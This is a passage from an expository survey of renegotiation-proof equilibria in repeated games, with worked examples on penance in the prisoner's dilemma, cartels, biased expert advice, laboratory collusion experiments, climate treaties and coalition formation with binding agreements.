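The cheat would like to be forgiven at once, but the victim refuses, because forgiving would mean getting 2 instead of 3 in the next round and nothing extra later.

To see how patient the players must be, compare the gain from cheating with its cost. A cheat gets 3 instead of 2 now, and −1 instead of 2 in the next round. Cheating does not pay if

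1 ≤ 3δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/3.

The cheat must also be willing to do the penance, which together with the cooperation that follows is worth

−1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) = (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

A cheat who defects again gets 0 in that round and faces the same penance in the next. Delay therefore multiplies the value of doing the penance by δ, which helps the cheat only if that value is negative. The value is zero or more when δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as under grim trigger.

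Eric van Damme proved in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) that cooperation survives renegotiation at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect. Early notes on the subject, which circulated in 1983 and 1984, had claimed otherwise. In the usual proof of the folk theorem, the victim punishes the cheat only because the cheat would otherwise punish the victim for being lenient. A victim who receives penance needs no such pressure. (From 1994 onward, economists studied whether penance could also hold climate treaties with many countries together.)

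### Which payoffs can survive

Farrell and Maskin generalised the idea in their Theorem 1. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs the players want to sustain, both above the players' floors. Sufficiently patient players can sustain them in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if, for each player i, there is a pair of actions aⁱ such that

- cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ, where cᵢ(aⁱ) is the most player i can get in one round by responding freely to the other player's part of aⁱ;
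- gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ, where gⱼ(aⁱ) is what the other player, j, gets when both carry out aⁱ.

The first condition means that the punishment hurts offenders even if they resist it. The second means that the punisher does at least as well during the punishment as under the agreement, and so has no reason to forgive.

After a breach, the players punish the offender for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If the offender resists, the punishment starts again. It must be long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, but short enough that the offender would rather complete it than keep restarting it. Such a length always exists when the players are patient.

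The conditions are also nearly necessary. If player 1 could get more than v₁ by resisting in the first round of the continuation that is worst for player 1, the worst that could follow would be the same continuation again, so player 1 would resist every time. If player 2 got less than v₂ from this continuation, both players would want to return to the original agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, penance meets both conditions for every pair of payoffs above the floor of 0. An offender who resists gets 0. The punisher gets 3, which is more than the roughly 2.67 available from any agreement that leaves the other player above 0. The test therefore permits everything the folk theorem permits with two players, including the lopsided agreement that averages 7/3 and 1. It also permits endless mutual defection, because that agreement has only one continuation and there is no other to compare it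 with.

The test is more restrictive for competing firms. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 2 minus total output. Together they can earn at most 1. If they split this equally and one cheats, the agreement can require that firm to produce nothing while the other supplies the whole market and earns 1. If the firm being punished produces anyway, it can earn at most 1/4, so both conditions hold.

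If one firm's agreed share is less than 1/9, the other firm would have to produce more than 4/3 to keep the first firm's profit below that share. Producing that much brings the price below 2/3, so the punisher would earn less than 8/9. It would rather forgive, because the agreement gives it more than 8/9. Each firm must therefore receive more than 1/9 of the collusive profit, whereas the folk theorem allows any positive share.

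If the firms compete on price instead, with the cheaper firm serving everyone, punishment is harder still. When the punisher charges a fixed price and makes a profit, the offender can undercut it slightly and earn almost as much. The two conditions then require the offender's agreed profit to exceed the punisher's. Since each firm must be able to punish the other, each would need the larger share. The punisher can avoid this problem by setting its price at random, but Farrell and Maskin calculate that even then, each firm must receive almost 32% of the collusive profit.

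### Can the outcome be efficient?

In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. Two players could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning, but in the one-shot equilibrium they choose at random and average 1/3. Whatever mixture of choices a punisher uses, the offender's best reply wins at least as often as the punisher could win with that mixture, so no punishment can favour the punisher over the offender. Even very patient players therefore cannot do better than 1/3 each in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

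Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, sufficiently patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium with efficient payoffs. The rock-paper-scissors example has no such equilibrium, but slight changes to its payoffs can create one. The result guarantees only that the agreement is efficient at the start, so the punishments may still be inefficient.

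In *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, Günther (2017) identified a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of Theorem 1. Players can reach some target average payoffs only by alternating between different outcomes, and they must order those outcomes so that there is never a moment when both would prefer to be at another point in the plan. Farrell and Maskin thought players could always alternate between one of the punishments and some outcome on the other side of the target. In Günther's counterexample, the target is 2.5 for one player and 1 for the other, and the players cannot reach a suitable second outcome by randomising independently.

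Günther's 2017 correction kept the theorem's conditions. The published version, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), makes them slightly stricter by requiring that at least one of the two punishers do strictly better during the punishment than under the agreement. Penance in the prisoner's dilemma easily meets this requirement, since the victim of a broken agreement to cooperate gets 3 during the punishment instead of 2.

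### Advice from a biased expert

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, apply the theorem to an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker. Each round brings a new problem, and only the expert knows the facts. The expert's messages are "cheap talk", meaning they don't directly affect either party's payoff and aren't binding. The decision-maker could threaten never to listen again after a lie, and this threat can sustain complete honesty in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But ignoring the expert forever would hurt both of them, so they would want to renegotiate.

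Suppose an official advises a minister on projects, half of which are good. The official gets 1 whenever the minister approves a project. The minister gets 1 for approving a good project or rejecting a bad one, and 0 otherwise. If the official is honest and the minister always acts on the advice, the minister averages 1 per project and the official averages 1/2.

The minister then cannot punish a lie without ending up worse off. Even during a punishment, the minister must receive an average of 1, and so must still approve every good project and reject every bad one. The official can exploit this by calling every project good.

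The minister can make punishment possible by agreeing to approve some bad projects too. Suppose the minister approves one bad project in three, so the minister averages 5/6 and the official 2/3. After a lie, the minister approves only two-thirds of the projects that the official calls good, and none of the others. If the official gives honest advice during the punishment, the minister still averages 5/6. The official can get at most 2/3, by calling everything good, which is no less than the official gets under the agreement. For the punishment to hurt, the minister must therefore approve slightly more than a third of bad projects under the agreement, which keeps the minister's average just below 5/6.

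Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that, in general, no weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium gives the decision-maker a payoff close to what completely honest advice would allow. They assume that the decision-maker has a different best action for each set of facts, and that the expert would sometimes prefer another of these actions. In the standard model of a biased expert, a larger bias lowers the best payoff the decision-maker can sustain, but that payoff always stays well above the payoff from ignoring the expert. If equilibria only had to be subgame perfect, the size of the bias would not matter to a patient decision-maker.

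The result requires that lies are eventually discovered. In the main model, each player observes the other's whole strategy after every round, but the negative result still holds if they see only the facts, the message and the action.

### What players compare a punishment with

The weak test compares an agreement's continuations only with one another, so Farrell and Maskin proposed a stronger one. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is worse for both players than any other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. This rules out endless defection between patient players, because both would gain by switching to cooperation backed by penance. That agreement passes the strong test, because no outcome is better for both players than one round of payoffs −1 and 3 followed by cooperation.

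Even a wasteful punishment can pass the strong test if every better alternative would itself collapse. Farrell and Maskin give an example in which two firms choose among high, low and "dirty" advertising. If one chooses high and the other low, the first earns 3 and the second 0. A firm that answers high advertising with dirty advertising earns 2, and its rival loses 2. The firms can average 1.5 each by taking turns choosing high while the other chooses low.

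To punish a cheat, the firms can have it advertise high while the cheated firm attacks it with dirty advertising. Afterwards they take turns again, but the cheated firm gets two turns in every three. It averages 2 both during the attack and after it. Both firms would do better during the attack if the cheat advertised low and let its rival earn 3. But no weakly renegotiation-proof agreement gives either firm an average above 2, so switching to another credible agreement can't make both better off.

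Some games have no equilibrium that passes the strong test, including the price-competition game when firms are very patient. The test may also be too strict, because it rejects an agreement whenever a better weakly renegotiation-proof one exists, even if that alternative would not survive further renegotiation.

Ray argues that the weak test is not even a satisfactory test of internal consistency. Suppose two players expect to settle into one of two equilibria, one paying them 1 and 2, the other 2 and 1. Neither equilibrium is better for both players, so these expectations pass the test. But players who believe in both equilibria could use them as rewards and punishments to support an outcome that pays each of them 8 today. They would then have little reason to accept payoffs of 1 and 2 tomorrow, and would abandon their original expectations.

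Bernheim and Ray proposed a less strict way of comparing agreements. Players may resist moving to a better agreement if they would later want to leave it for part of the old one. In that case, the old agreement undermines the new one. An agreement is "consistent" if it undermines, directly or through a chain of other agreements, every agreement that undermines it. Consistent agreements always exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, at some intermediate discount factors, players in every consistent agreement move through a repeating cycle of behaviour.

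*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (Pearce, 1987) dropped internal consistency. Suppose a breach leads to a short price war that hurts both firms. They would like to end it, but they may realise that if they always forgave breaches, they could not collude at all. In Pearce's theory, they accept the price war unless another equilibrium is better for both even at its worst moment. Grim trigger still fails in the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 1/2, because penance never leaves a player with less than 1, while grim trigger can leave both with 0. Under Pearce's definition, the welfare loss from renegotiation disappears as players become very patient.

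Dilip Abreu, Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti adapted this reasoning in 1993 to symmetric games between players with equal bargaining power. In their version, a player may object to a punishment by pointing to another equilibrium in which no player's payoff ever falls that low.

| Definition | Players reject a punishment if … |
|---|---|
| Weakly renegotiation-proof | another continuation of the same agreement is better for both |
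| Strongly renegotiation-proof | any weakly renegotiation-proof agreement is better for both |
| Consistent (Bernheim and Ray) | a better agreement exists that the present one cannot undermine in turn |
| Pearce | another equilibrium is better for both even at its worst |
| Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti | it gives a player less than anyone ever gets in another equilibrium |

These definitions assume that once players have renegotiated, the old agreement loses its force. Peter DeMarzo assumed instead that any player can later insist on returning to it. Geir Asheim showed how such a right can discourage renegotiation. If a player cheats and then asks the victim to drop the punishment, the victim may pretend to agree, cheat in turn, and then insist on the original plan, which contains no penalty for the victim's cheating.

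Like Ray, Farrell and Maskin confined their analysis to two players. (Theorists studied renegotiation by subgroups of a larger group from 2003 onward.)

### Paying for forgiveness

Penance can fail as a punishment if players can pay each other to skip it. With a discount factor of 1/2, penance followed by cooperation is worth 1 to the cheat and 5 to the victim, a total of 6. Immediate cooperation is worth 4 to each player, a total of 8. If the cheat pays the victim anything between 1 and 3 to skip the penance, both are better off.

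Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, found punishments that withstand offers to renegotiate. The offender pays a fine and plays unfavourable actions for some time. A single fine might not be enough, because the required amount can grow without limit as players become more patient, while each player's income per round is fixed. They assume that this income is more than three times the largest gain or loss in the underlying game. Patient players then always have a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, even in games that have none without side-payments, and all such equilibria are nearly efficient.

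Coase's prediction of efficient bargaining thus extends to agreements that nobody can enforce. Any efficient division that leaves both players above their floors can survive, so the result does not determine how they will share the gains. Baliga and Evans also concede that an offender might refuse to pay a heavy fine because it seems unfair, even if refusing leaves the offender worse off. Goldlücke and Kranz (2013), in *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, later characterised the payoffs that survive several versions of the test when players can pay each other, including when they are not very patient.

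Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, object that the literature on renegotiation-proofness does not model how the parties bargain or what happens when they fail to agree. In strikes and lockouts, for example, both sides knowingly waste money during a dispute. Renegotiation-proofness in effect assumes that players behave the same way whether or not they reach an agreement, so they have nothing to bargain over.

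Miller and Watson let the players negotiate and pay each other at the start of every round. If the players fail to agree, no money changes hands and they follow a fallback plan until the next negotiation. The fallback can depend on who has cheated, and it may be wasteful. If they agree, they choose the plan with the highest total payoff and divide the gain over the fallback according to their bargaining power. A *contractual equilibrium* is a plan that meets these conditions after every history and under which no player gains by choosing a different action.

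In the prisoner's dilemma, penance can serve as the fallback. Suppose the players have equal bargaining power and a discount factor of 1/2. Skipping the penance raises their total payoff from 6 to 8, and they split the gain equally. To do this, they cooperate at once and the cheat pays the victim 2, which leaves the cheat with 2 and the victim with 6. Cheating is now worth 3 + 2/2 = 4, the same as keeping the agreement.

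The cheat fares better than under penance alone, so the players must be more patient for cooperation to last. In these bargains, the harshest possible fallback leaves a cheat with an average of 1 per round. Cooperation, which averages 2, is worth keeping if

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 1 × δ, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

The threshold was 1/3 when the players could not bargain over the punishment. In equilibrium the players always reach agreement, so they never carry out the fallback, but it determines how much cooperation they can sustain. Miller and Watson prove that every finite two-player game has a contractual equilibrium at every discount factor, and that all contractual equilibria of a game produce the same total payoff. In some games, this total depends heavily on how bargaining power is divided.

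### Renegotiation in the laboratory

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested whether a chance to renegotiate makes people less likely to collude. In their two-stage game, two players each choose a low, medium or high price. If both choose high in the first stage, each earns 60. A player who undercuts with a medium price earns 114, and the other loses 24. In the second stage, each player earns 120 if both choose high, 90 if both choose medium and 30 if both choose low. All three outcomes are equilibria.

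Players can collude at the high price in the first stage only if they will punish cheating with low prices in the second. A player who cheats then earns 114 + 30 = 144, less than the 180 from keeping the agreement. But after someone cheats, both players would rather forgive than punish, as in Ray's two-stage game, and the cheat would then earn 114 + 120 = 234. Theory therefore predicts that players who can talk between the stages will not collude.

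Students played the game up to 20 times with changing partners, and could not communicate in the first ten games. By the tenth, only 4% chose the high price in the first stage. From the eleventh game, some groups could chat freely before each game. Their collusion rose sharply, then declined for several games before recovering, with 72% choosing the high price in the last game. The groups that could also chat between the stages colluded even more, and their collusion never declined.

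Renegotiation weakened punishment, as the theory predicted. After one player had cheated, somebody proposed returning to the high price in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of those pairs did return to it. When players could chat between the stages, 65% of those whose partner had cheated still chose the high price in the second stage, compared with 45% when they could not chat. As a result, cheating was profitable. By the 15th and 16th games, players who broke an agreement earned 35 more on average than those who kept one.

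Cooper and Kühn think most players kept their agreements anyway because they did not want to be scolded. Of the players whose partner had cheated, 73% scolded the partner. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Players lose almost nothing by scolding, and they can do it while still agreeing to return to the high price.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The 56 players who were never scolded broke only 2% of their agreements, while the other 20 broke 49%. This contrast is partly expected, because players were usually scolded for cheating. Those who were scolded still broke 52% of their agreements afterward. If fear of scolding sustained collusion, it must have done so among players who were never scolded. Cooper and Kühn add that managers may care less about a rebuke from another firm than students do about one from a fellow participant.

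In experiments where players chose messages from a fixed menu, they could forgive a cheat but had no way to express anger, and the results fit the explanation better. When Cooper and Kühn let players renegotiate only by announcing an intended price, collusion did not change. Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström found in 2010, in a similar experiment, that renegotiation reduced cooperation.

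## 1994 onward: climate treaties as a test of renegotiation-proofness

Climate treaties became the main application of renegotiation-proofness because they fit its assumptions well. No court can compel a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. Diplomats also meet openly and can reopen the terms at any time, which members of an illegal cartel may find difficult. The obvious way to punish a cheat is for other countries to abandon their own emission cuts, but this also hurts the countries that impose it, because they suffer from the extra pollution too.

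*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled treaties in two ways, one of which was an infinitely repeated game with renegotiation. Barrett concluded from both models that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would do without one.

### Why large groups forgive

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) uses a simpler version of the repeated game, in which each country either cuts its emissions or does not. For example, a cut might cost the country that makes it 4 and benefit every country, including that one, by 1. A country that cuts alone then loses 3. If all N countries cut, each gets N − 4, so they benefit only if N is at least 5.

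Barrett extends two-player penance to many countries. After a breach, the cheat alone cuts emissions for one round, and then everyone resumes cutting. With five countries, each of the others gets 1 during the penance and would also get 5 − 4 = 1 by forgiving the cheat at once, so they have no reason to forgive. With ten countries, the penance still gives each of the others 1, but forgiveness would give them 10 − 4 = 6, so all nine would rather drop the punishment, as would the cheat.

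In general, if a cut costs c and is worth b to each country, the punishers will not forgive as long as

b ≥ bN − c, that is, if N ≤ 1 + c/b.

But cooperation is worthwhile only if N is greater than c/b. In this version, full cooperation can therefore last only among the smallest number of countries that could gain from it.

That number may still be large. If a cut costs the country making it 149 and is worth 1 to every country, 150 countries can sustain a treaty, but each gains only 1 from it. If the cost falls to 49, 150 countries could gain 101 each, but no more than 50 can sustain full cooperation. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can include every country only when countries have little to gain from it.

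Barrett shows that obedience to treaties would not solve the problem, because states can still refuse to sign. Some legal scholars had argued that sanctions hardly matter because states generally obey the treaties they sign. Suppose that signatories always keep their word and choose what is best for them as a group. In the ten-country example, five sign. If one of them left, the other four would gain nothing by cutting emissions and would stop, so the leaver would lose. But the five keep cutting if a sixth country stays out, so that country gets 5 outside the treaty and would get only 2 by joining.

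Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The parties also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, had no comparable way to deter free riders.

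### Smaller cuts by everyone

Barrett's first remedy, published in 2002, was a "consensus treaty", which keeps every country in by asking less of each. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, derive that when countries can make partial cuts, the most each can gain from a renegotiation-proof treaty is b²(N − 1)/c.

With ten countries and the earlier numbers, this is 9/4 = 2.25 each, compared with 6 from full cuts. Each country makes 37.5% of a full cut. After a breach, the cheat must make a full cut for one round while the others each make 25% of one. The punishers then get 2.25 each, the same as under the treaty, so they don't gain by forgiving. A cheat who refuses also gets only 2.25, from the others' cuts.

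A more ambitious treaty would fail because the punishing countries would gain more from forgiving a cheat. For punishment to leave them as well off as forgiveness, they would have to keep up more of their own cuts, and the cheat would benefit too much from those cuts to be deterred. As the number of countries grows, the sustainable cut falls towards a quarter of a full one.

### Fewer punishers

Froyn and Hovi found in 2008 that all countries can make full cuts if only some of them punish cheating. For example, if one of ten countries cheats, then in the next round it cuts, four others stop cutting, and the remaining five keep cutting.

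| | During the punishment | With immediate forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four punishers | 6 | 6 |
| Each of the five bystanders | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |
| The cheat | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |

The punishers enjoy six cuts without paying for any, so they do no better by forgiving. The cheat gained 3 by cheating, since it received 9 instead of 6, and loses 4 in the next round. Cheating therefore does not pay if

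3 ≤ 4δ, that is, if δ ≥ 3/4.

The same threshold makes the cheat willing to do its penance. If five countries punished, each would get only 5 and would rather forgive. Three punishers would be too few, because the cheat would lose only 3, and only in the next round. In this example four is the right number of punishers however many countries sign, so the punishment stays credible as the treaty grows.

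The total number of cuts shows how much is at stake in the choice of treaty.

| Treaty | Cuts with 10 countries | Cuts with 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries sign and cut fully | 5 | 5 |
| Every country makes a partial cut | 3.75 | about 26 |
| Every country cuts fully and four punish a breach | 10 | 100 |

In the 1997 paper, Barrett had considered using fewer punishers and rejected the idea. Froyn and Hovi disagree with him about whose consent is needed to cancel a punishment. Barrett requires that no country other than the cheat would prefer forgiveness, and the bystanders plainly would. Froyn and Hovi use the standard definition of weak renegotiation-proofness, under which the punishment stands unless everyone strictly gains by dropping it, so each punisher in effect has a veto.

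The punishers may accept payment to give up that veto. The five bystanders lose a total of 20 during the punishment, so they could pay each of the four punishers 1 to forgive the cheat and still be much better off. Barrett shows that if the countries other than the cheat can pay one another, no choice of punishers improves on the original limit. The case for full participation therefore depends on the punishers being unable or unwilling to accept such payments.

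A treaty also has to settle who will punish cheats. According to *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*, this matters because punishers can stop cutting emissions, so countries may compete for the role. In 2006, Asheim, Froyn and colleagues proposed solving this with two regional treaties, each of which punishes its own cheats. In the ten-country example, two treaties with five members each would work, since a cheat's four partners would be the punishers. In 2011, Heitzig and colleagues proposed a way to avoid extra pollution altogether, by shifting more of the next round's cuts onto countries that fell short while keeping the total constant.

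In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), Asheim and Holtsmark extended the result to countries that can choose any level of emissions, with each further cut costing more than the last. They proved that an efficient treaty can always survive renegotiation if countries are patient enough. A treaty can then have both many members and deep cuts. Less patient countries may have to settle for shallower cuts.

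The longer a breach takes to detect, the more patient countries must be for a treaty to last. The Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years, and Fujita and Takashima note that its reporting rules would reveal a breach only two or three years after that. If a round lasts eight years and countries discount the future at 3% a year, the next round's payoff has a weight of 0.79, which is just enough to sustain the treaty in the ten-country example. At 5% the weight is 0.68, and the treaty fails.

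### How long a treaty should last

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, models treaties that expire and have to be negotiated again. Countries negotiate limits on emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit in the next treaty. Countries foresee this and invest less as a negotiation approaches. If treaties expire very soon after they are signed, the loss of investment can leave every country worse off than with no treaty.

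A longer treaty postpones this problem, but it commits countries to limits that may turn out to be wrong. The best length is therefore shorter when the future is more uncertain, and longer when technology lasts longer or spreads more easily to other countries. Kyoto's second period lasted eight years. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries update their pledges every five years.

Renegotiation can restore the incentive to invest. Suppose the countries start with very strict limits, which stay in force unless they all agree to change them. After investing, they negotiate looser ones. A country that has not invested would suffer under the strict limits and so bargains from a weak position, which gives every country a reason to invest beforehand. Harstad shows that this can produce the efficient outcome, even though the countries repeatedly loosen limits they had agreed to.

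The length of a treaty also affects who joins. In the earlier example with four identical countries, a member did better by leaving if the other three continued. In a treaty with three members, each gains 5.5 and would also get 5.5 by leaving, because the remaining two would cut emissions less. So at most three countries will join, which is a standard result in models of this kind.

Harstad and Marco Battaglini found that larger coalitions are possible when the members also choose how long the treaty lasts. If a country that was expected to join stays out, the others may sign a short treaty and wait for that country to join. They make little green investment because they expect to bargain again soon, and the extra emissions hurt the absent country, which makes staying out less attractive. With a discount factor of 0.9, up to 12 countries can cooperate if the marginal cost of green investment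 rises 1.1 times as fast as the marginal cost of using less energy, but only four can if it rises twice as fast.

The threat works only if the others would prefer to wait. Whether it works also depends on the timing of investment. Eichner and Kollenbach showed in 2023 that when short treaties do not discourage investment, coalitions are small again.

Less demanding negotiations can also attract members. Harstad models how demanding they are with a weight w, between 0 and 1, that each country gives to the other members' interests when it makes its pledge. Up to 1 + 2/w countries will join, which is three when w = 1, as in the standard model, and 21 when w = 0.1. Each of the 21 makes the same cut as each of the three, because the larger membership offsets the smaller weight. But if most countries would join anyway, a low weight only makes their cuts smaller. Harstad uses this to explain the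 move from Kyoto, where 37 countries accepted binding limits, to Paris, where almost every country sets its own pledge.

### Unequal countries, hidden breaches and new governments

Most of these results assume identical countries, but economists have also simulated a treaty among twelve unequal world regions. With one round of renegotiation, the only renegotiation-proof coalition consists of China and the United States. With more frequent rounds, larger coalitions can hold together early on, because renegotiation also gives members chances to punish a defector, rather than just a way to escape punishment as in Barrett's model. Several of these larger coalitions cut emissions further and produce a higher global payoff, but a treaty among all twelve regions is never stable.

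Kerr, Lippert and Lou point out that when countries are unequal, many would reject the efficient treaty without transfers, leaving only partial or shallow agreements. Günther and Hellmann (2015), in *Local and Global Pollution and International Environmental Agreements in a Network Approach*, give an example with seven countries, one of which is a central country that neighbours the other six. Pollution harms all seven and also does local damage between neighbours. If the local damage from a unit of pollution is at least 1.5 times the global damage, the central country prefers no treaty to full cooperation, because it would have to make very large cuts for its neighbours' benefit. When every country has the same number of neighbours, a global treaty can survive renegotiation.

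*International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* avoids transfers by grouping similar countries. Coalitions of two or three countries can then last if the discount factor is at least 1/2. But each coalition ignores how its emissions cuts benefit the others, so together the small coalitions still cut less than one global treaty would.

Imperfect monitoring weakens all these arrangements. Harstad shows that when countries are less likely to detect a breach, they may have to agree on smaller cuts. In the ten-country example with four punishers, suppose a cheat escapes detection one time in five. The cheat's expected loss falls from 4 to 3.2, so the discount factor must be at least 0.94 instead of 0.75. The countries cannot fix this by adding a fifth punisher, because the punishers would then prefer to forgive.

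Most of the models also treat emissions as if their effects vanished after each round, but this is less of a problem. According to Fujita and Takashima, Kratzsch and colleagues found in 2012 that full participation was still possible when greenhouse gases accumulate, and that it was easier to reach for long-lasting gases.

Changes of government are harder to accommodate. Harstad treats each country as a single decision-maker acting for its citizens and leaves out elections. But the government that breaks a treaty may be out of office when the penance begins. Suppose a government cares only about its own time in power. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 70% chance of surviving to the next round, it gives that round's payoff a weight of 0.63. That is too low to sustain the ten-country treaty, even if the country's citizens are patient enough to want it kept.

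## 1997 to 2007: binding agreements that can or cannot be undone

Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, examined what groups could get by leaving negotiations before signing. They found that three or more parties can fail to reach an efficient outcome, even with full information and binding contracts. Economists widely accept Coase's prediction that bargaining under these conditions will be efficient, but Ray and Vohra found that it generally holds only for two parties.

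### Walking out of the talks

Ray and Vohra imagine all the players starting in one negotiating room. Any group can leave for a room of its own, but it can never come back or join another room. Players in the same room can bind one another to any joint plan, but they cannot make agreements with players in other rooms. The players in each room therefore do what is best for them as a group, given what the players in other rooms do.

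An equilibrium binding agreement is a plan that no group can improve on by leaving, once it accounts for how everyone else would regroup. The definition builds up from the case where every player is alone, in which the agreements are the Nash equilibria. When players belong to larger groups, a threat by some of them to leave counts only if it leads to a stable arrangement that makes them better off. If that arrangement requires other groups to leave as well, those groups must also have a reason to leave.

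Coalition-proofness also rules out a plan only if some group has a deviation that would last, but it assumes that everyone outside the group keeps to the original plan. In Ray and Vohra's theory, the others notice that talks have broken down and respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only coalition-proof plan, but in their theory two players who can make binding commitments will agree to cooperate, because a player who refuses to sign can expect the other to defect.

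The three-firm cartel from the first section passes this test. When m independent firms or cartels compete, each earns D/(m + 1)², where D reflects the size of the market. A firm that left the cartel would raise its profit from D/12 to D/9 only if the other two stayed together. They would split up, because each would earn D/16 alone but only D/18 together. The firm that left would then also earn D/16, which is less than the D/12 it earned in the cartel.

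With five firms, the same reasoning destroys the full cartel.

| Arrangement | The firm that leaves | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| All five in one cartel | D/20 | D/20 |
| One leaves, four stay together | D/9 | D/36 |
| One leaves, four form two pairs | D/16 | D/32 |
| All five compete | D/36 | D/36 |

The four remaining firms earn more as two pairs than as one cartel. The pairs will not split further, because if one broke up, the other would follow and each firm would get D/36. The first firm can therefore count on D/16, which is more than its D/20 share of the full cartel.

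Ray and Vohra calculated that the full cartel is stable with two, three, four or nine firms, but not with five, six, seven or eight. It lasts when the smaller arrangements that might replace it would be unstable. It was an open question whether the pattern continues beyond nine firms. "Efficient" here means best for the firms. Their customers, who are not players in the game, gain when the cartel fails.

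The problem also arises outside cartels. In another of their examples, three players get 2.6 each if they all act alone. If one acts alone and the other two form a pair, the loner gets 3.7 and the pair get 2.7 each. Every plan for all three gives at least one player less than 3.7, so that player leaves. The other two then stay together because 2.7 is better than 2.6. This result holds under small changes to the payoffs and does not depend on the leaver being optimistic about what the others will do.

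All three could still gain from a new, unequal contract that gives the loner more than 3.7 and each of the others more than 2.7. The model rules this out because separate groups cannot merge. Ray and Vohra call this "a serious issue that is neglected in our model", although they add that renegotiating might only provoke the next objection.

### Whose consent a change needs

Later models differ mainly in what can happen after the players sign. An irreversible agreement ends the bargaining for its signatories, who can neither admit new partners nor release one another. One way to make an agreement irreversible is to put it in code that nobody can change. (From 2004 onward, theorists studied commitments made by programs and mediators.)

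A renegotiable agreement stays in force until its signatories change it. According to Ray and Vohra's 2013 survey, a change needs the consent of everyone whose coalition it alters. If the members of a coalition only want to divide its earnings differently, everyone whose share changes must agree. But a player who loses because others form a coalition elsewhere has no veto.

A temporary agreement expires after a fixed time, and its members can then join others without asking their former partners. Some political coalitions let a majority change the terms, and models of purges from 2006 onward do not require the victim's consent.

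The survey shows how much the rule matters with a version of the public-good problem from the first section. If all three players work together, they get 12 each. If one stays out, that player gets 16 and the other two get 7 each. If nobody cooperates, they get 6 each.

As before, one player walks out if agreements are irreversible, and the total falls from 36 to 30.

If agreements can be renegotiated, the other two can break up to bring back the one who left. All three then sign a contract that gives each of them 12, and it lasts because nobody can leave without the others' consent.

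With temporary agreements, a player can leave again in any later round. The leaver gets 16, then 6 when the other two split up, and then 12 once all three cooperate again. Staying is better over those first two rounds if

12 + 12δ ≥ 16 + 6δ, that is, if δ ≥ 2/3.

Now suppose the outsider gets 19 instead of 16. A player then gains by leaving at every discount factor below 1, because 19 + 6δ is more than 12 + 12δ. The players repeat a cycle in which they all cooperate, one leaves, the other two split up, and they all cooperate again. They average about 9.67 each.

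### Building the grand coalition in steps

Renegotiation can also help when the core is empty. In the earlier example where any two of three players can earn 6 and all three can earn 8, irreversible bargaining leaves one player out. The survey's general explanation is that when a player who rejects a proposal has some chance of making the next one, patient players will form the grand coalition at once, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition earns more per member. Here a pair earns 3 per member and the grand coalition only 2.67.

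Seidmann and Winter (1998), in *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, proved that the grand coalition always forms if players can continue bargaining after they put an agreement into effect. If the core is empty, however, the grand coalition cannot form in one step.

In the example, two players first sign a contract that secures them 6, then bargain with the third over the extra 2 that all three can earn together. If the three split this extra equally, the original pair get about 3.67 each and the newcomer gets about 0.67. The pair can safely admit the third player because their contract stays in force until both agree to replace it, so the newcomer cannot lure one of them away.

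A player who proposed the grand coalition at the start would have no such protection. Each of the others could refuse and form a pair instead, so each would demand about 3.67, leaving the proposer with only 0.67. The players therefore begin with a pair and lose 2 in every round until they admit the third player.

In *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, Hyndman and Ray (2007) extended the result to strategies that depend on the full history of play. They assumed that an agreement can change only if all its signatories consent. Without externalities, the players always end up with an efficient arrangement.

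One obstacle was that pessimistic expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose four players can earn 3 together, and each of two separate pairs can earn 1. Once the players have formed those pairs, they could gain 1 more by all joining together. But if they expect anyone who rejects a proposal to demand all of that gain next, they will reject every proposal, and nobody will have a reason to make one.

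Hyndman and Ray avoid this outcome by assuming that players are willing to benefit others when they lose nothing by doing so. If a proposal fails, the proposer's existing contract stays in force, so the proposer loses nothing by trying. Other players would reject the proposal only if they expected something at least as good, and the proposer would not mind that.

### Partners who dare not separate

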